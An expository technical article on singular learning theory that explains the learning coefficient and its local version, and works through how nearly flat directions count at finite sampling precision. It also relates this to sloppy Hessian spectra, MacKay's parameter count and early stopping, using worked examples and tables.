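# Asymptotic learning coefficients and finite-time effective dimension in neural networks

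## What is the learning coefficient, and which limit defines it?

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a statistical model is around the parameter settings that fit best. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 2000. In a simple model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is typically smaller, because the parameters can change in many ways without changing what the network computes. Researchers now estimate λ for trained image and language models to compare solutions and look for moments in training when a network acquires new structure.

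The theory defines λ for a Bayesian learner in the limit of unlimited data. Engineers train large networks by gradient descent on the data they have and then stop, so it is not obvious how λ relates to the resulting networks.

### Weights, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. We write w for a setting of all d weights. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network predicts with weights w. It is the average, over the distribution the data come from, of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. In practice we have only n training samples, and averaging over them instead gives the training loss L_n(w).

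Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, starts from initial weights and repeatedly moves them a short step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Its result is whatever weights it has reached when training stops.

Bayesian learning produces a distribution over all weight settings instead of following a path through them. It starts from a prior φ(w), the probability density over weight settings before any data arrive. It multiplies the density at each w by exp(−nL_n(w)), the probability that w gives to the training data, and rescales the result so that the total is one. This gives the posterior, and a Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over it.

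The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, its eigenvectors give perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss may be constant along that direction, or it may rise more slowly than quadratically.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular when a single setting w₀ minimises the loss and every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is positive, and singular otherwise. Linear regression is the standard example of a regular model, while neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models are singular. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a simple example of why networks are singular. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the preceding matrix can take any values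 without changing the output.

### Counting dimensions by volume

Choose a small tolerance ε and ask how much of weight space has loss within ε of the minimum. Call that volume V(ε), weighted by the prior. It shrinks as ε goes to zero, and Watanabe's theory gives the form in which it does so:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant. The exponent λ, a positive rational number, is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry. Its multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and the law is a plain power law. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so good settings are plentiful.

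*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ in bits. When m = 1, halving a small loss tolerance shrinks the volume of weights within that tolerance by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to locate them.

Three losses show how this works, and all three yield to pencil and paper.

For a single weight w between −1 and 1 with loss w², the loss is at most ε when |w| ≤ √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). So λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

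Now let the loss be w⁴. The condition becomes |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), so the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁸, the interval has length 0.0002 for w² and 0.02 for w⁴. The second derivative of w⁴ at zero is zero, so counting positive Hessian eigenvalues would give this model a dimension of zero, even though the loss rises as w moves away from zero. The blog post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses cases like this to argue for determining dimension from the volume exponent. The effective dimension is 2λ, which is 1 for w² and 1/2 for w⁴.

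The third loss has two weights, u²v² on the square from −1 to 1, and it vanishes along both axes. Points qualify when |uv| ≤ √ε. Write s for √ε and look at one quadrant. Where u is below s, every v qualifies, which gives an area of s. Where u runs from s to 1, v can go up to s/u, and integrating s/u gives s · log(1/s). Add the two pieces and multiply by four quadrants:

V(ε) = 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

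For small ε the logarithmic term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for one weight with loss w², even though there are two weights. The extra logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin, where u and v tie for the smallest exponent, and the multiplicity m counts the tied coordinates.

The general method extends this to any analytic loss (one equal to its own power series near each point). Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, explains that a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees new coordinates in which the loss minus its minimum is a product of even powers. If coordinate j appears in this product with power 2k_j, and the change of coordinates scales volume by that coordinate to the power h_j, then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that reach it.

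Finding those coordinates is often hard, but the same review gives two shortcuts for losses in separate weights. The coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. For example, a small network with three weights in Watanabe's 2012 paper has the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c′ = ab + c, a shift that preserves volumes, turns the loss into c′² + a²b⁴. The first term contributes 1/2. In the second term, a² has coefficient 1/2 and b⁴ has coefficient 1/4, so their product contributes 1/4. The total is 3/4, compared with 3/2 for half the number of weights, and it agrees with Watanabe's full calculation.

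### Why a regular model has λ = d/2

Near the minimum of a regular model, the loss is approximately ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d w_d²) in coordinates along the Hessian's eigenvectors. Here the h's are the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are all positive. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/h_i) along direction i. Its volume is a constant times ε^(d/2), divided by the square root of the product of the eigenvalues. So m = 1 and λ = d/2, with each weight contributing 1/2 to λ.

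The eigenvalues affect only the constant c. In the limit, a direction with eigenvalue 100 and one with eigenvalue 0.000001 both add exactly one half to λ. At a fixed tolerance ε, the two directions may behave very differently, and a scale-dependent coefficient λ(ε), the exponent at that tolerance, would reflect the difference.

The limit is still worth taking because it gives an exponent that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Rewriting a network in smoothly different coordinates, for instance by rescaling its layers against each other, changes V(ε) at every fixed ε even though the network behaves the same. Lau and colleagues prove that the exponent stays the same under any such change, because the change can only multiply the volume by a bounded factor. A measure with this property must ignore bounded factors, including steepness along a curved direction.

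In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 if the prior gives positive density to the best weights. (With Jeffreys' prior, which vanishes at singularities, λ is at least d/2.) How far λ falls below d/2 depends on the architecture and the data. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for the exact λ of deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with nothing nonlinear between them. Such a network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units, 10 outputs and no biases has 60 weights, so d/2 is 30. If the true map has rank 3, the formula gives λ = 25.5, an effective dimension of 51. This is nine less than the number of weights because any invertible 3-by-3 matrix, which has nine entries, can be inserted between the two layers along with its inverse without changing what the network computes.

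Few exact values are known for more realistic networks. Aoyagi also covers three-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. But according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), general formulas for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions remain largely unknown outside special cases. Researchers have to estimate λ by sampling for anything like a modern language model.

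### The free energy formula

The volume law would be a geometric curiosity if it did not also control Bayesian learning. The link is the free energy, minus the logarithm of the posterior's total weight before rescaling:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Watanabe's theorem is that, as n goes to infinity,

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

where w₀ is a best setting of the weights and O(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. Lower free energy means that the model gave the data a higher probability. The first term is the cost of misfit and the second is the cost of complexity.

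A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much less than 1/n contribute almost fully to the integral, and weights whose loss exceeds it by much more contribute almost nothing. So the integral is about exp(−nL_n(w₀)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is about n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula. Because the tolerance ε is about 1/n, the limit of small ε becomes a limit of large n. λ is called the "learning coefficient" because, in the same limit, the expected error on fresh data, measured from the best possible predictor, falls as λ/n when the model can represent the truth.

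*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), the newest restatement, uses the same formula. It also takes the local learning coefficient to be half of a threshold that algebraic geometers define for a set of polynomials or other analytic functions, so values from the algebraic geometry literature may need to be divided by two.

The theorem requires that the weights lie in a bounded region, that the loss be analytic, that all best-fitting weights give the same predictions, and that the log-likelihood vary only by a bounded amount near those weights. The last two conditions hold automatically if some setting of the weights reproduces the truth exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. In ReLU networks, the kink in the ReLU can also make the loss non-analytic.

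### One solution at a time

The λ defined so far describes a whole model, but a trained network is at one point in weight space. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same exponent for a single minimum, with V(ε) measured only inside a small ball around it where no point has lower loss. The minimum need not be a global one. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the best-fitting settings, because the most degenerate of them supplies most of the volume as ε shrinks.

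A local version of the free energy formula applies to each ball, so one can compare two solutions within the same network. A solution with higher loss but lower λ can have more posterior probability than the other at small n but less at large n, because nL grows faster than λ log n.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with exact values for both. The network is trained to reconstruct six inputs after compressing them into two hidden units. It has 18 parameters (twelve weights and six biases). Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and good solutions place the arrow tips at the corners of a regular polygon. The hexagon represents all six inputs, while the pentagon leaves one out and has higher loss.

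The coefficients follow from a count. Rotating the hexagon costs nothing, so 17 of its 18 directions matter and λ = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its bias, so λ = 7. The losses are 0.04819 for the hexagon and 0.06874 for the pentagon. Chen and colleagues also include a constant for the prior, which gives large weights less probability: 6.38 for the hexagon, 3.62 for the pentagon. Adding up nL, λ log n and the constant gives these free energies:

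| Samples n | Pentagon | Hexagon | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.4 + 43.5 + 3.6 = 81.5 | 24.1 + 52.8 + 6.4 = 83.3 | Pentagon |
| 601 | 41.3 + 44.8 + 3.6 = 89.7 | 29.0 + 54.4 + 6.4 = 89.7 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 68.7 + 48.4 + 3.6 = 120.7 | 48.2 + 58.7 + 6.4 = 113.3 | Hexagon |

Differences in free energy are logarithms of odds. The formula gives odds of about 6 to 1 for the pentagon at n = 500 and about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon at n = 1,000. To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each n, and saw the switch between n = 600 and n = 700.

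The asymptotic formula matches well at n = 600, but the match depends on the constants. Without them, the crossover moves from 601 to about 445. The theorem guarantees that bounded terms eventually become negligible, but it doesn't specify the n at which this happens. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the match below about 400 samples.

### Samples, temperature and training steps

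People mix up three quantities when they discuss the learning coefficient, partly because adding samples, lowering the sampling temperature and training for longer can each look like "more learning".

Watanabe's theorem applies in the limit where the number of samples in the dataset, n, goes to infinity while the network stays fixed. It does not cover enlarging the network as the dataset grows.

The researcher chooses the sampling temperature. Its inverse, β, multiplies the loss in the posterior, changing exp(−nL_n(w)) to exp(−nβL_n(w)). Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting β = 0 leaves only the prior. In Watanabe's 2012 proof, the volume factor depends on n and β only through their product, so nβ acts as the sampling precision, and the sampler resolves loss differences of roughly 1/(nβ). Practical estimators of λ often use β = 1/log n. With a million samples, β is about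 0.07 and the smallest resolvable loss difference is about 0.000014.

To leading order, in the range the proof covers, lowering the temperature is as good as collecting data. But if β increases while n stays fixed, the sampler concentrates on the best fit to the particular training set, including its chance features. The theorem concerns the loss on the whole population, and only more samples bring the training loss closer to that.

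Watanabe's theorem does not involve the number of training steps, t, which counts how many times gradient descent has updated the weights. As Levine points out, the theorem is Bayesian, while gradient descent is not. It describes the posterior, which does not depend on t. A sampler that approximates the posterior also takes steps, but its users want it to reach equilibrium, the state in which its distribution has stopped changing and no longer depends on where it started. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach such a state.

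The polygon experiments show that increasing t can have a different effect from increasing n. Chen and colleagues also trained their network by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of data. They used 1,000 samples, well past the crossover, and ran for thousands of passes through the data. Training moved in jumps from high-loss polygons with low estimated λ to lower-loss ones with higher λ, much as the free energy formula would suggest if t took the place of n. Some runs reached the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never observed the transition from pentagon to hexagon, which the posterior makes near n = 600. They suggest that this transition may be improbable at each training step, and state that transitions in n and transitions in t need not be related.

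A trained network has seen a finite number of samples and taken a finite number of steps, and the temperature used to measure its λ need not correspond to anything in its training. It is therefore unclear which of these limits, if any, the network approaches.

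## How much does a nearly flat direction count at finite precision?

All curved directions count equally in the limit of infinite nβ, but no measurement reaches that limit. At finite nβ, a direction barely affects the result if the loss along it rises by less than about 1/(nβ) over the whole region that the sampler explores. How much a weakly curved direction counts therefore depends on nβ and on the size of that region.

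### The exponent at a fixed tolerance

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, simply leave out the limit. They define a scale-dependent learning coefficient,

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε

which is the slope of log V against log ε at a chosen tolerance. If V is a constant times ε^λ, the slope is λ everywhere. Otherwise it changes with ε and settles at λ only as ε goes to zero. Twice λ(ε) is the effective parameter count at that tolerance. (They apply it to a loss that measures how far the outputs move from those of the trained network, which helps when the network is not at a minimum.)

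Their reason is that they want to reverse-engineer trained networks, and they think of a network after finitely many training steps as an algorithm plus noise that nobody needs to explain. Two weight settings that differ only in the noise should count as the same function, but in the limit they count as different, however small the difference in loss.

Their example has a single weight and the loss c²w² + w⁴, with c small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. At tolerances well above c⁴ the quartic term dominates, the allowed interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is close to 1/4. Well below c⁴ the quadratic term dominates, the length is 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is close to 1/2. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4) and the second length with c² in place of c. Both look like misprints. The second is harmless, since the exponent stays the same, but for c = 0.01 the first would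 put the crossover near 0.3 instead of near 10⁻⁸.)

The slope in between is easy to work out. If the allowed interval runs from −w to w, then λ(ε) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²). For c = 0.01 this gives:

| Tolerance ε | Largest allowed w | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0997 | 0.251 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0308 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0079 | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0010 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
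| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

So the direction counts as 1/4 until nβ reaches about 10⁸, and as 1/2 after that. With the usual choice β = 1/log n, that takes about two billion samples. The model is regular by Watanabe's definition, because its one Hessian eigenvalue, 2c², is positive, but with fewer samples it would still behave like the singular model w⁴.

### Why a weak direction needs a boundary before it drops out

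Low precision by itself does not hide small curvatures. If the loss is ½hw² and w is unconfined, the length of the allowed interval is proportional to √ε at every tolerance ε, so λ(ε) is exactly 1/2, however small h is.

A weakly curved direction stops counting only when another constraint limits the weight before the loss does. Suppose w must stay between −r and r. When ε is larger than ½hr², every w in that range keeps the loss within ε, so the volume doesn't change with ε and the direction contributes zero. With r = 1, a direction of curvature 100 starts to count when ε falls below 50, and one of curvature 0.000001 starts when ε falls below 0.0000005.

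Practical samplers replace the hard boundary around the solution w* with a Gaussian tether, which multiplies the density by exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2), where γ = 1/r². They also replace the hard cutoff on loss with a weight of exp(−nβK), where K is the loss in excess of the minimum. The natural counterpart of V(ε) is then Z(nβ), the average of exp(−nβK) over the tether's Gaussian. When V shrinks as ε^λ, Z shrinks as (nβ)^(−λ), so the coefficient λ is the rate at which −log Z grows with log(nβ). Differentiating shows that this rate equals nβ times the average excess loss of the sampled weights.

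For a quadratic loss with Hessian eigenvalues h_i, the sampled weight along direction i is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). Its average excess loss is half of h_i times that variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

coefficient = ½ · Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ)

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives this expression as part of a more general one that also allows a slope. Each direction contributes between 0 and 1/2, and exactly 1/4 when its curvature equals γ/(nβ). A direction with ten times that curvature contributes 0.45, and one with a tenth of it contributes 0.045. The tether and the sampling precision together determine this gradual cutoff.

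Suppose ten directions have eigenvalues 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 10⁻⁹, with γ = 1. All ten are curved, so the asymptotic coefficient is 5.

| Sampling precision nβ | Coefficient | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10⁴ | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 10⁶ | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| 10⁸ | 4.24 | 8.5 |
| 10¹⁰ | 4.95 | 9.9 |
| 10¹² | 5.00 | 10.0 |

Each tenfold rise in nβ brings one more eigenvalue past the cutoff and adds about 1/2 to the coefficient, until no directions are left. With a million samples and β = 1/log n, the coefficient would be 2.68, a little over half its asymptotic value. Increasing r loosens the tether, which has the same effect as raising the precision. At nβ = 10⁴, the coefficient is 1.25 for r = 0.1, 2.25 for r = 1, and 3.25 for r = 10.

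The free energy changes too. In this example the complexity term, −log Z, is ½ · Σ log(1 + nβh_i/γ), which equals 12.0 at nβ = 10⁴. The asymptotic expression, 5 log(nβ) plus a constant that depends on the eigenvalues, gives −5.8. But −log Z can't be negative here, because Z is an average of numbers no greater than one. Until the smallest eigenvalue passes the cutoff, the coefficient rises roughly linearly with log(nβ), so the complexity term grows roughly as the square of log(nβ). If it were fitted with a straight line against log(nβ), the slope would depend on the range of sample sizes.

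### MacKay's count

This sum appeared much earlier in *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992), which fits smooth curves to noisy data and counts "good parameter measurements". For each direction, MacKay divided the curvature due to the data by that curvature plus α, the strength of a Gaussian prior, and added up the results. If the data's curvature is nβh_i and γ replaces α, the count is exactly twice the tethered coefficient. It ranges from zero, when the prior determines everything, to the full number of parameters.

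In that setting, the count was used to calculate the expected misfit to the data. Each well-determined parameter inevitably fits some of the noise, which lowers the sum of squared errors, divided by the noise variance, by about one. With N data points, the expected misfit is therefore N minus the number of well-determined parameters, whereas the textbook correction subtracts the total number of parameters.

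Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied MacKay's count to deep networks, replacing his α with a free constant z. They also proved a limit on the count for Bayesian linear regression with fewer observations (n) than parameters (k). The posterior variance exactly equals the prior variance in k − n directions, so the data can determine at most n directions.

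### Sloppy spectra

The ten eigenvalues above follow a pattern that Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) describe in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*. They review a large class of scientific models in which each direction matters less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. They measure how much a direction matters by its eigenvalue in the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly a model's predictions change as its parameters move. This matrix equals the Hessian of the loss when the model reproduces the data distribution exactly. They call the few directions with large eigenvalues stiff and the many with small ones sloppy.

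The standard example of a sloppy model is a sum of decaying exponentials with unknown rates. Lowering one rate and raising another leaves the sum almost unchanged, so the data determine some combinations of rates very well and others, the sloppy directions, hardly at all. The loss still curves along a sloppy direction, whereas it stays exactly constant as a hexagon rotates in the polygon network. A sloppy direction therefore contributes a full 1/2 to the asymptotic learning coefficient.

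When the log-eigenvalues are evenly spaced, the coefficient in the tethered formula rises by 1/2 each time nβ grows by the ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a twenty-parameter model of a small neural circuit in the crab, whose eigenvalues spread almost evenly over ten orders of magnitude. With two eigenvalues per order of magnitude, the coefficient from a tethered measurement would rise by about 1 for each tenfold increase in nβ.

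They also examined an artificial network, a twenty-layer image classifier with about 270,000 weights, trained until it classified every training image correctly. A handful of eigenvalues were large, about as many as there were classes. The rest formed a tail with density close to 1/h, so they were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no obvious lower end. The tail grew during training as moderate eigenvalues shrank into it. When they shuffled the labels, the network still reached a perfect fit, but the moderate and large eigenvalues became more numerous instead, which shows that a sloppy spectrum depends on the task as well as the architecture.

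Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trace this to the inputs in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025). For a linear model with squared error, the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues are those of the input correlation matrix. They computed such matrices for image pixels, text embeddings and sound spectrograms. In all three, the eigenvalues were spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale over a very large range.

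Even spacing may not describe every network. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Hessian spectra of well-trained networks follow simple power laws, which changes how the coefficient should be extrapolated. If the k-th largest eigenvalue falls as 1/k^s, the number of eigenvalues above the cutoff grows as (nβ)^(1/s). A tenfold rise in precision then multiplies the coefficient by a fixed factor, whereas under even spacing it would add a fixed amount.

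Measurements on whole networks don't settle how much a nearly flat direction counts either. In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) estimated a network's learning capacity from the rate at which test loss falls as the training set grows. This quantity, modelled on heat capacity in physics, equals half the number of weights in a regular model, so it is comparable to λ. They trained 100 networks at each of about fifteen dataset sizes, fitted a smooth curve to the test loss and differentiated it. An image classifier with 298,542 weights had a learning capacity of 5,805, which doubles to an effective parameter count of about 11,600, or 4% of the weights. A recurrent text network with 13.5 million weights had a learning capacity of 5,777, so its effective parameter count was under 0.1% of the weights.

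These figures are rough. For a small digit classifier, the estimate was 609 with an uncertainty of 560. The fitted curve was a sigmoid in log N, which partly built in the rise with sample size and the eventual levelling-off. The estimates also used ordinarily trained networks in place of posterior samples. Even with perfect data, the heat-capacity version can differ from the tethered coefficient at finite nβ, because for a quadratic loss it squares each direction's fraction before adding. In the ten-direction example at nβ = 10⁴, it gives 2.03 instead of 2.25.

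*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite answer. It directly measures how local volume changes with a loss cutoff for Pythia 31M, a small language model, and for a small image classifier. For Pythia, the slope of log volume against log cutoff was consistent with d/2, the value expected if every weight counted fully. The image classifier behaved similarly for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻².

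The paper suggests two causes. Its cost function compares the network's output distribution with the original one and is less degenerate than the training loss, and its Gaussian prior cuts off flat directions. The first is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the tethered formula, in which the slope falls below d/2 when a Gaussian confines a direction before the loss does. A more important cause may be that the method searches outwards for the radius at which the cost reaches the cutoff. A typical line through weight space has some component along the stiff directions, so the cost rises quadratically along it even if most directions are flat. Unless the search finds the rare flat lines, it will return a slope of d/2 for almost any network.

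### Slow convergence at an exact singularity

So far the gap between the finite value and the limit has come from curvatures that are small but not zero. An exact singularity can be slower still. On the square, the loss u²v² has volume 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so

λ(ε) = 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε))

At ε = 10⁻⁴ this is 0.41, and the shortfall disappears only as fast as one over a logarithm.

This happens because the allowed weights form a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre. At distance u along an arm, v can be as large as √ε/u, so every tenfold range of u contributes the same area. As ε falls, the arms get thinner, but they also gain a further range of u near the crossing, and its area offsets part of the shrinkage.

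Replacing the square by a Gaussian tether of radius r changes the details. Cai solves this case exactly, and when nβr⁴ is large the coefficient is approximately

1/2 − 1/(log(16 · nβ · r⁴) − 0.577)

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. At nβ = 10⁴ and r = 2 this gives 0.43. Getting to 0.45 takes an nβ of about 3 million, and 0.475 takes about 10¹⁵. To come within 1% of the limit, nβ has to be near 10⁸⁵. For comparison, a single quadratic direction with curvature 1 and the same tether is within 1% once nβ passes 25.

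Cai also ran a sampler on this loss at nβ = 10⁴, with the tether's centre slightly off the crossing, and got an average of 0.398 over five runs. This is 20% below the textbook value of 1/2. Numerical integration with the same tether and precision gives 0.430, so about two thirds of the gap is not sampling error.

The free energy formula extends this result to other singularities. Its term (m − 1) log log n lowers the coefficient at finite precision by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). With a million samples and β = 1/log n, each unit of multiplicity above one lowers the coefficient by about 0.09. The multiplicity of a real network is generally unknown, so we can't add the correction back.

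### What the rank of the Hessian can bound

Researchers can't compute λ exactly for most networks, but the Hessian at a minimum narrows it down. If d₁ of the d eigenvalues are non-zero, then

d₁/2 ≤ λ ≤ d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4

provided the prior is positive there. To see why, choose coordinates near the minimum in which the loss splits into d₁ squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other d − d₁ coordinates. The addition rule for separate weights, which *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses in its study of models of test answers, then applies. The squares contribute d₁/2. The remainder has no quadratic terms, and it can't begin with cubic ones, because a cubic term would take the loss below its minimum on one side. It therefore rises no faster than the fourth power of distance, and contributes at most 1/4 per coordinate. If it is exactly flat it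 contributes nothing.

In known cases, λ can equal either bound or fall between them. The loss w⁴ has rank zero and reaches its upper bound, λ = 1/4. The loss u²v² also reaches its upper bound, λ = 1/2, where the lines u = 0 and v = 0 cross. The deep linear network with 60 weights has nine exactly flat directions, and its λ equals the lower bound of 25.5. Watanabe's three-weight network has rank one at the origin and λ = 3/4, halfway between its bounds of 1/2 and 1.

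All of this assumes we can tell which eigenvalues are zero. In c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.01, the eigenvalue is 0.0002. Because this is not exactly zero, the rank is one and λ is 1/2. If a program discards eigenvalues below 0.001, the rank is zero and the bounds on λ become 0 and 1/4. The first table shows that each answer fits the volume at some tolerance.

A numerical rank also doesn't bound the finite-precision coefficient. In the ten-direction example at nβ = 10⁴, keeping eigenvalues of at least 10⁻⁴ gives a rank of five and bounds of 2.5 and 3.75, but the tethered coefficient is 2.25, below both. The bounds are correct for a different loss, in which the five smallest eigenvalues are zero and the other five count in full. Bauer and colleagues found no lower end to the tail in a trained classifier, so the numerical rank of such a network depends mostly on the threshold.

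### Who chooses the cutoff

At present, whoever runs the measurement chooses the precision, which determines how much a nearly flat direction counts. The sample size suggests one starting point. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that an efficient code for a regular model specifies each weight to about 1/√n. This corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log-probability lost by using one distribution in place of another) of about 1/n between the model's predictive distributions. Any finer precision adds more bits to the description of the weights than it saves in encoding the data.

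Estimates of the local coefficient usually follow a convention instead. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, sets β = 1/log n and adds a Gaussian tether of strength γ. That β comes from the theory, but the user chooses γ, so the cutoff on curvature, γ/(nβ), depends on the user's choice.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari describe a different cutoff, derived from bounds on test error. Their effective dimension counts the Hessian eigenvalues larger than the prior's strength divided by 2(N − 1), where N is the number of samples. In the ten-direction example with N = 10⁴, five directions are above this cutoff, which gives a coefficient of 2.5, compared with 2.25 for the gradual cutoff.

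MacKay chose the strength of the prior, α, from the data. The most probable α is the one at which α times the sum of squared weights equals the number of well-determined parameters. In a curve-fitting example with 60 basis functions, this gave α = 2.5, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 5.0. The rule does not carry over to the tether. MacKay's prior is centred on zero, so making it very strong damages the fit, whereas tightening the tether never damages the fit because the tether is centred on the solution. Applying the same rule would therefore give an infinitely tight tether and a coefficient of zero.

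Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of cutoff an open problem and would let it depend on the question. For someone who trains several networks on one task from different random starts, they suggest a tolerance about as large as the variation between those networks. That is sensible for finding structure that the networks share, but it would be a poor choice for predicting how one of them improves with more data. The length of training also imposes a cutoff, which may differ from the one chosen for either purpose.

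Work on sloppy models has had the same problem for longer. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) finds no clear cutoff between stiff and sloppy parameters in earlier work, and calls a model sloppy when its smallest eigenvalue is about a thousandth of its largest or less. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) also finds no precise threshold, and calls a model non-sloppy when its eigenvalues span at most three orders of magnitude. A model whose eigenvalues span exactly three orders of magnitude is therefore sloppy under the first convention but not the second.

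The main obstacle, which better conventions would not remove, is that eigenvalues depend on how the model is parameterised. Transtrum and colleagues point out that switching a rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column of the Fisher matrix by 1,000, and so its diagonal entry by a million, while every prediction stays the same. In the ten-direction example, that change could raise an eigenvalue from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 and its contribution at nβ = 10⁴ from 0.0005 to 0.4995, if the tether keeps the same strength in the new units. Networks allow similar changes, such as scaling one ReLU layer up and the next one down, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterisation. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not depend on coordinates, but their proof applies only to the limit.

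A cutoff is easiest to defend when the coefficient hardly depends on it. In the c²w² + w⁴ example, the coefficient is about 1/4 for any tolerance between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, and about 1/2 for any tolerance below 10⁻¹⁰. With an evenly spaced spectrum, the coefficient keeps changing until the cutoff has passed the last eigenvalue, so a coefficient for a sloppy network means little unless nβ and γ are reported with it.

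## Is stopping training early the same as measuring at finite temperature?

Stopping gradient descent after a finite time imposes a cutoff on curvature, much as a tether does for a posterior. The weights quickly approach their minimum along directions where the loss curves strongly, but barely move along directions where it curves weakly. Adding up the fraction of the way the weights have moved toward the minimum in each direction gives nearly the same effective dimension as a tethered posterior at a matching precision. But the posterior spreads out along the weakly curved directions, whereas the trained network stays close to its starting point along them.

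### How far each direction moves

The simplest case is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The training time T is the learning rate (the step size) multiplied by the number of steps, so 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give T = 10⁴. On a quadratic loss with its minimum at w*, the weight along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature h obeys

dw/dt = −h(w − w*)

No other direction appears in this equation, so each one can be solved separately:

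w(T) − w* = (w(0) − w*) · exp(−hT)

By time T, the weight has moved a fraction 1 − exp(−hT) of the way from its initial value to the minimum. This fraction is close to 1 when h is well above 1/T, and close to 0 (roughly hT) when h is well below it, so the cutoff is 1/T. The cutoff for the tethered posterior was γ/(nβ), so T corresponds to nβ/γ.

For the spectrum of ten eigenvalues used earlier, from 1 down to 10⁻⁹, with γ = 1, the two compare as follows:

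| Curvature h | Fraction closed at T = 10⁴ | Tethered parameter count at nβ = 10⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| All ten directions | 4.74 | 4.50 |

Most of the gap comes from the directions at and just above the cutoff, where the exponential approaches 1 faster. Stopping at T = 5,600 instead would give 4.49. Either way, training ten times longer adds about one direction, as does a tenfold increase in nβ.

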